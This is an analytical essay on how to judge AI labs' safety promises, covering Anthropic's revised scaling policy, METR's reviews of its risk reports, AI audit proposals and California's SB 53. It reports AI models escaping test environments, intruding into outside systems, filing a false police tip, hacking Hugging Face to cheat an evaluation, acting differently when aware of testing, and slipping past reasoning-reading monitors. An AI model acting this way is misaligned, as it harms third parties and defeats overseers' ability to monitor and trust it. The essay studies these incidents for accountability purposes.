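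The same month, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance", but it told The Midas Project that the existing ones applied. It later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google may have done the testing privately, but it changed its explanation only after someone pressed for an answer.

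xAI's rule was easier to check because it contained a number. The company had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49 percent. That may reflect real improvement, though a score just under the limit deserves a second look.

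Gallagher chose these cases because they looked like failures, so they don't show how often companies keep such rules. They do show why the comparison needs a separate record of how companies interpreted each rule when it was about to apply. The comparison should also note which document has legal force. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. According to Gallagher, the legal document attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Any company has reason to promise less in a document that a state can enforce, but the difference between the two documents indicates which promises Anthropic was willing to be sued over.

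### The companies' reasons

The institute's reviewers called the weakened pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and argued that they had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The pledges did get weaker, but the companies may have had good reasons.

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons on the day version 3.0 took effect. The first is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead and set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said more bluntly that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

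The argument is plausible, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and others carry on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

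The second reason is that the early thresholds were badly drawn, as Anthropic learned from testing its models. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in 2025 without being sure that its models required them, which is good evidence that the old policy affected its decisions.

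An ambiguous threshold is a reason to draw a better one, but it doesn't explain why a company that has clearly crossed the new threshold should be free to continue if a rival is careless. That part of the change depends almost entirely on the argument about competition.

Anthropic's third reason was that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". This is a reason not to promise such security by a certain date. But the old pledge required a pause if that security wasn't reached, so the objection is to how long the pause might last.

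Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the work on version 3.0, defended the change. He said he had been pushing for it for about a year and denied that pausing alone had ever been a central aim. He said the policy was meant to make companies build safeguards sooner and give governments something to copy. He thought it had succeeded in making models harder to misuse, but had also drawn attention away from ordinary security work. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

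Karnofsky's most useful point is that the old rules put the people who do the testing under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a different answer could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. He is not a neutral judge of that, since he is an employee defending his own work, but his admission that the pressure existed is fairly credible because it goes against his company's interest. Dropping the requirement to slow down relieves the pressure, but letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would also relieve it and would keep the requirement in place.

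### Telling learning from retreat

Companies should be able to correct a bad rule, so loosening a clause does not by itself show bad faith. Four questions help distinguish a correction from a retreat.

**Did the company give notice before the rule applied?** Anthropic made the change before declaring that any model had reached the higher levels, which counts in its favour. But it published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, two weeks after writing that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about misalignment, and Anthropic published a report of that kind anyway. A pause was more likely at later levels, and Karnofsky said the company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. A notice period of 60 days, for example,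 would let staff and critics object while the old rule was still in force.

Outsiders can check the claim about ambiguous biology tests against published results. The claim that a unilateral pause would make the world less safe is much harder to test, because it depends on how rivals and governments would respond.

**Does the new safeguard serve the same purpose as the old one?** Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, with outside review when a report covers highly capable models and is heavily redacted. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". Reports may embarrass a company into acting, and disclosure seems to have helped with share buybacks. But a report only describes the danger from a model that the pause pledge was supposed to stop.

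One test is whether any of a company's changes make its rules stricter. Some of Anthropic's do. Version 3.2 of its framework lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which gives people with no financial stake in the company more control over who inspects it. A framework that only became looser would deserve more suspicion. However, the stricter changes so far mostly concern procedure, and a company can make many changes of that kind without giving up much.

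On this evidence, Anthropic learned from experience about thresholds and retreated on pausing.

Anthropic later did more than its revised commitment required. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

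A company that had dropped its pause pledge to race ahead would be less likely to delay a model. But Anthropic is the only source for the original date and the reason for the delay, and models often run late. The delay should be easier to judge in January, if Anthropic publishes what it improved and who decided that the improvement was sufficient. Even so, the delay does not restore the old pledge, because Anthropic chose to delay and could choose differently next time.

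### Promises to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that all three set demanding conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company promised to go first.

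Conditional promises can still be useful. Suppose each of two labs would rather pause together than race, but would rather race than pause alone. If each promises to stop when the other does, and each can check that the other has stopped, the two promises are enough to produce a pause. But a lab that prefers racing in every case can make the same promise without giving anything up if it expects the condition never to be met. A lab therefore best shows its sincerity by working to bring the condition about, such as by accepting inspection or supporting a law that would bind everyone. Amodei has asked Congress for rules, and Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. OpenAI has called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop", which is weaker evidence until it proposes some.

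OpenAI moved closer to a specific proposal on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They also said that "every frontier lab should be willing to make" a commitment never to give up human control in order to build superintelligence (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

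Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He described a version of the idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which each lab could adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. A lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone.

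Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words or word fragments. Better models score lower, so a limit would be a score that labs agreed not to go below.

Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a second stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve problems, and the loss measured after the first stage doesn't reflect it. If the limit were a perplexity of 6, a lab could stop the first stage at 6.1 and put all its remaining computing power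 into the second, making its model much more capable while staying within the limit. Labs would also have to measure perplexity on the same text, because a model scores better on predictable writing.

| Promise or proposal | What would trigger a stop? | What would end it? | Who would decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 | Scaling outruns safety procedures | Adequate safeguards | Anthropic |
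| Anthropic's promises since February 2026 | A highly capable model, plus a clear lead or careful rivals | A strong safety case, safeguards as good as rivals', or loss of the lead | Anthropic |
| Calls for a joint pause, 2026 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| OpenAI's common limits, November 2026 | Reaching a limit that labs have yet to set | A milestone in understanding and monitoring | Each lab, unless they agree on a judge |

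Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures, and two rivals publishing figures that labs usually keep secret is a modest but real step. If labs can adopt limits individually, OpenAI can set its own first limit, choose the text it will use to measure perplexity, and name the person who will judge whether its monitoring is good enough, all without anyone else's agreement. The level of the limit matters most, because labs would find it easiest to agree on one that none of their next few models will reach, which they could all respect without slowing down.

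## What outside inspection can establish

If labs ever agree on a limit, someone will have to judge whether a model has reached it and whether the safeguards are good enough. A lab that judges this for itself is asking the public to take its word. An outside inspector can do better, but how much they can establish depends on what the lab lets them see.

### Five levels of access

The simplest form of inspection is reading what a company publishes. An outsider may also use the model, interview staff, read internal records, or work inside the company long enough to watch people make decisions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the last of these, in which evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can follow a model through training.

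| Access | Can it show that a company ignores its policy? | Can it show that the policy doesn't work? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Only if a promised document is missing or late | Sometimes, if the argument is weak | Whatever the company left out |
| Use of the model | Yes, if a promised safeguard is absent | Yes, if the safeguard fails | Versions the outsider can't use |
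| Staff interviews | Yes, if staff describe skipped steps | Partly, through their doubts about the tests | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |
| Internal records | Yes, with dates and names | Partly, by redoing the analysis | Records the company doesn't hand over |
| Continuous inspection | Yes, including lapses between reports | Partly, by comparing forecasts with events | Dangers nobody can yet measure |

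Greater access helps an inspector much more with facts the lab already knows than with questions nobody there can answer. With test logs and minutes, an inspector can establish that a lab ran a test before release and that the right person read the result. But if nobody at the lab knows whether the test would catch a dangerous model, the inspector won't know either.

Inspectors often combine several levels. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal materials, written answers and staff interviews. Written answers are probably the weakest of these, because a company has time to polish them, whereas an interviewer can ask follow-up questions.

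Some lapses go unnoticed by the company too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological misuse that had gone undetected for eleven months. Interviews would not have revealed the gap, because no employee knew about it, but repeated testing of the screening might have.

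Checking each model at release also leaves long gaps, and labs use models internally before they release them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies had no right to approve the industry-level report, but METR did not design this pilot to hold them robustly to account. In a later progress report, METR (2026) judged periodic assessments of whole companies more promising than checks on one model at release.

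### A proposal for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a full audit, in which auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. The comparison with regulations and best practice matters because a company can keep every promise in a weak policy.

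The proposed scope covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They would see compute allocations and governance records as well as the models. That access would probably have settled the dispute over how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received.

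Brundage and colleagues also proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommended Level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organization. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no audit today can rule out significant deception by the company, which would require Level 4.

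To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. It also recommends a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Findings would expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. Several contributors work for METR and other organizations that assess AI. Such organizations could gain from a larger market for audits, but the proposals would also restrict how they work.

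Cotra (2026), who works with METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing was premature. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and methods for measuring the danger are unsettled. Cotra therefore recommended that investigators concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evidence, and it would be easier to spot an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator.

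An audit is well suited to checking a claim such as "we tested the model before using it internally". Whether the test was any good is a scientific question that an auditor's approval can't settle. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures, which narrows their disagreement with Cotra. They differ more on publication, since Brundage and colleagues would allow redacted public reports while boards and sometimes regulators saw everything.

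### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic kept its promise of regular risk reports by publishing one in February 2026 and another in August. METR's review of the August report shows that a company can keep such a promise and still leave much unproven.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on three main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without being noticed. The second is that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone undetected. The third is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic considers more likely. The company rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in February.

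*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed with the rating, relying much more on the first support than on the other two. A model that can't carry out a long, covert plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if training has given it harmful aims. But this reassurance weakens as models improve. If safeguards had been the main reason for the low rating, Anthropic could try to strengthen them as its models improved.

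The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. That doubt is a serious problem for the policy's purpose, because a report gives little warning if it would probably reach the same conclusion about a safe model and a dangerous one. The reviewers' best guess was still that the models weren't dangerous.

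METR saw the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of only the published version would therefore have overestimated monitoring, one of the three supports.

This was still a limited inspection. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's report, so they were mostly checking the company's account of itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small edits after Anthropic's feedback but changed none of their conclusions during publication.

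A second review, which had much better access, covered the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because the two reviews covered different dangers, the sharper disagreement can't be attributed to access alone.

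Outside criticism has had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. A better-argued report is an improvement, but the safeguards may stay the same.

### Incidents as a test of practice

Incidents show how a company's safeguards and staff perform when something goes wrong. It is useful to know who found the problem, how long it took to tell the people affected, and what changed afterwards. Anthropic's disclosures in the second half of 2026 include much of this information.

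| Incident | Who found it | When the public learned of it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions into outside systems during security tests | Anthropic | 30 July | Real-time blocking and wider monitoring |
| A fourth intrusion, from January | Anthropic, in August | September | A much larger search of past records |
| Unsanctioned actions during a UK AI Security Institute test in July | The institute | 4 August | The institute stopped enabling internet access as standard |
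| A false tip to Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic | October | Anthropic suspended live internet access for internal evaluations |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test. The search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident about seven months after it happened, while assembling records for METR to examine. This is only one case, but it suggests that preparing for an inspection can reveal problems before the inspector has read anything.

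The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. In October, however, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, including the false tip to the police, and called the impact minimal. Outsiders can't tell whether September's search missed these cases, didn't cover them, or found them but Anthropic considered them too mild to mention.

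Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam and apparently did little damage, but police investigating unsolved murders have good reason to want to know quickly. Slow detection points to weak monitoring, while a slow report after detection may mean that the company was reluctant to admit the problem. To let outsiders distinguish between the two, a company should publish the dates when the incident happened, when staff noticed it and when the affected party was told.

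The UK AI Security Institute's case is a useful comparison because the institute, an outsider, ran the test and held the records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The institute published its account within about five weeks. It had deliberately enabled internet access, so it was reporting a weakness in its own procedures as well as the model's conduct.

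A developer's first account of an incident also needs checking. In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet and the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs, and it now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

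Between those accounts, Anthropic repeated the milder version in a letter to Congress, which said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The letter is among the criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that it could have been handled better. The company deserves credit for the correction, but the first version had favoured it while lawmakers were paying attention.

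Some of the changes were substantial. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. When the company tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents, those that block actions live caught them reliably. Another type, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the setting was simulated. Publishing this failure is good evidence of candour. The successes are weaker evidence that the monitors will catch the next incident, since Anthropic already knew what they had to find.

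### Do safety tests measure safety?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues asked whether better scores on safety benchmarks reflected progress on safety. They combined ordinary tests of ability into one capability score for each of several dozen models, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety results had a strong positive correlation with capability, so a lab could improve them by building a more capable model and then present the improvement as safety work.

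Suppose a lab's new model scores 81 on a truthfulness test, up from 60 for its previous model, but other models of the same ability average 80. The new model may well be more truthful, which benefits its users, but only about one point of the 21-point gain could be evidence of special effort by the lab. Ren and colleagues found that some safety benchmarks tracked capability only weakly, so this problem may not apply to all of them.

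Later work has focused on a different worry, that a model may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. In March, METR (2026) warned that models' awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic's August risk report lists the same possibility among its limitations. Cotra added that training may simply have taught models to do well on the benchmarks.

The intrusions gave these doubts some practical support. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

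The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show what they would do if they believed they were dealing with real people, even though the result looks like a large improvement. Anthropic was cautious about the result for this reason, and the same caution applies to similar claims by other labs.

These tests are still worth running. A bad result is strong evidence of a problem, and new tests based on past incidents can stop a lab from repeating them. A good result supports only the claim that the model behaved acceptably in the situations the testers thought of. A promise to "pass safety evaluations" is weaker than a promise to investigate and publish any serious difference between the model's behavior in tests and in use.

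### Whistleblowing channels

Staff may know that a test was poor or that a manager ignored the result, but confidentiality agreements can stop them from telling an inspector. The agreement for METR's investigation of the intrusions permitted Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. Such permission is more useful than a general statement that the company welcomes criticism.

Most companies also have an internal channel for complaints, but it is of little use if complaints go to the manager responsible for the problem. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They said ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.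 California's SB 53 now protects some reports by lab staff, but breaking a voluntary commitment may be legal, so a channel limited to illegal conduct would miss most breaches of the commitments discussed here.

An outsider can judge a channel for employees to report concerns by asking whether it covers broken safety promises, whether someone outside management receives the reports, and whether the company has waived any agreement that would punish employees for speaking. The number of reports that led to a change is more informative than the total, and a company could publish that number every year without identifying anyone.

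A whistleblower may also be mistaken or know only some of the facts. Embedded evaluators could check a whistleblower's claim against internal records without exposing the employee, provided staff can contact them privately. In an open office, being seen talking to an evaluator may reveal who complained.

### How an audit becomes ceremonial

A competent audit can still change nothing, often because its scope is narrow. Jurkovic and colleagues stated plainly that they had reviewed one section of one report. If a company then advertised the model as "independently reviewed", most readers would assume somebody had examined much more.

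Another problem is that the client chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat's factories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the sensible standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits that standard awkwardly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would fund the work directly and that Accenture was already the largest user of its coding tool, Claude Code.

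Accenture is large enough to survive losing this client, which is some protection. Anthropic also acknowledged that money from a common pool or a government would be better, but neither source exists yet. Until one does, the contract's terms for dismissing the evaluator matter a great deal, and the public should be able to read them.

METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the staff, distance and authority to check the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties do not prove bias, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic. But financial auditors face stricter rules about personal relationships, and the stakes in AI safety are hardly lower.

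Secrecy can also make an audit much less useful. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported in October that six METR evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, which could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic could still redact private information, as it did in METR's November assessment of its AI research. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. This protects the public from hidden deletions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

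The last weakness is that the evaluator has no power over releases. In an essay that Gyges quotes, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at its own discretion. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal backing. METR also has no regulator backing it, as the US nuclear industry's safety body did.

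Without such a regulator, an evaluator's main influence is the threat of bad publicity, and the strength of that threat depends largely on timing. METR published its October review three months after the date its conclusions applied to, and by then Anthropic had already tested a successor to Mythos 5. A lab could give its evaluators more influence by promising not to release a model, or use it widely inside the company, until the evaluators have published their findings and the lab has responded to them.

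## Applying the tests to governments

A government can give inspectors the legal power to demand records or hold back a model, which METR lacks. It can also fine a company for breaking a promise. But governments announce policies to please voters, or allies at a summit, and the minister who announces a policy rarely carries it out. That job falls to an agency that may have no budget or staff for it, so an outsider should check both before suspecting bad faith.

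| Signal | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A law that lets an official demand information, impose a fine or stop a release | Nobody uses the power |
| Appropriated money | A sum in a budget that the legislature has passed | The sum is too small for the work |
| Filled posts | Named people doing the job | They have no access to models or records |
| Met deadlines | A dated document or decision | The document is empty |
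| Published results | Findings that name a company or model | The agency publishes only convenient findings |
| Enforcement actions | An order, a fine or a lawsuit | The motive has little to do with the policy |

An agency can have legal power, money and staff years before it has any results to publish. Enforcement is the most informative signal, but it can take years, and if every company obeyed the law, the agency would never have a reason to act.

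### How US agencies carried out earlier AI orders

*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2022) examined whether federal agencies had met the requirements of two executive orders and a 2020 law on AI. The Stanford University researchers could publicly verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Of the agencies they examined, 88 percent had not produced a required plan identifying their authority to regulate AI, and roughly half or more had not filed an inventory of their own AI uses.

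The 40 percent is a minimum, because agencies may have done some of the work without publishing it. That is a poor excuse for a missing plan or inventory, though, since both were meant to tell people outside the agency what it was doing. The researchers pointed to a lack of senior leadership and resources. Most of the tasks were paperwork, and none required a company's cooperation.

Later figures are better, but they include flawed inventories. The Government Accountability Office (2023), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* that 20 of 23 agencies had reported their AI uses, but 15 of those 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. The compliance rate falls from 87 percent to 22 percent if only complete and accurate inventories count.

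In September 2024 the same auditors reported that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the management and staffing requirements the auditors had selected from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. This result isn't comparable with the Stanford figure, because the selected requirements were few and mostly administrative. Full compliance with them did not protect the order, which President Trump revoked four months later, on his first day back in office. A new president can revoke an executive order even if agencies have fully carried it out, but a law is harder to undo.

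### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These developers must publish a transparency report for each model they release and a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

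According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents.

The most important provision for judging commitments penalizes a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. It appears in *California § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025), alongside penalties for failing to publish documents or report incidents. Breaking a promise in a published framework therefore has a legal consequence that breaking the same promise in a blog post lacks. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the section, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

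The act protects staff who assess or manage a developer's risks from retaliation when they report violations of it, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Because breaking the framework is a violation, the protection covers reports of broken promises in that document, but not of broken pledges a company makes elsewhere.

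But the company writes the framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The bill could therefore reduce policy–practice decoupling without reducing means–ends decoupling, since a company can faithfully follow a framework that does not work.

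The penalties are small as well. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered and much less for OpenAI or Anthropic. Fines for several violations would add up, and a company preparing to sell shares may fear an official finding more than the fine. Still, a company that would lose more than $1 million by delaying a release for a day has little financial reason to obey.

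### The law's first tests

The first test came within weeks, when the Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had broken the law and its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said its tests and internal experts had found that the model could not work independently for long periods, so the safeguards were not required under its reading of the framework.

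OpenAI's reading is possible, but the timing counts against it. The company explained what the clause was meant to say in the safety report that accompanied the release. SB 53 lets a company change its framework, so OpenAI could have corrected the wording before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

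Unlike the White House accord, the law gives someone outside the company the power to settle such an argument. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors have good reasons for this practice, but it means an outsider can't tell whether the office cleared OpenAI, was still investigating or never opened a case.

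The second test exposed a gap in the law. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Companies generally have to report a loss of control only if it leads to injury or damage. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily.

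A high threshold is partly justified, because an office that received a report of every odd thing a model did in testing would soon stop reading them. But two models breaking out of a lab and into another company is close to the kind of event the law exists to reveal. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argued that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024. Wiener also wrote that bill, so he is not neutral, but the July hack supports his argument on reporting.

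Other laws may cover conduct that SB 53 does not. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general told OpenAI on 4 August that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection law. They cited reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The letter is an accusation based on public reporting. Evidence of enforcement would be a lawsuit, a settlement or a formal demand for documents. The reported disconnection could also matter under SB 53, because a company that promised such monitoring in its framework can breach the framework without any reportable incident.

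OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but later asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. This wording would apply to OpenAI's own hack, so the request is more than a gesture. But OpenAI did not give up much by making it. The company had already started paying for stronger controls, and Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" against smaller rivals. Whether the legislature changes the definition matters more for judging California.

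### What California does next

The state did act in September, although much of what it did will take years. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations. The other requires a public agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The deadline is clear and legally binding, but it falls two years after the White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, money and staff for the register in the state's next budget would be a sign of progress.

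Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Stanford study found that federal agencies had failed at this kind of task, so the order deserves little credit until the plans appear and are carried out.

SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. This work seems to be under way, since Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published advice in September that Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan had prepared for the department's workshops on implementing the law.

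In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) advise on how to put California's SB 53 into practice. They describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. They argue that early decisions will shape the system for years, particularly decisions about which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones. They also want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

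This is sensible advice, and the July hack shows why the point about incidents is urgent. But verification needs public money and technical staff, and without them California would have to rely on trust. One contributor has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, a small sign that the office is hiring people who know the subject. Others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which doesn't discredit the report but does show which employers a state has to outbid for such people.

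The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary of incidents in 2027. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, so outsiders won't be able to use it to compare companies. A low total could mean either that models caused few incidents or that the threshold excluded most of them. The summary would be more useful if the office also counted the reports it received below the threshold.

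### A voluntary federal framework with compulsory results

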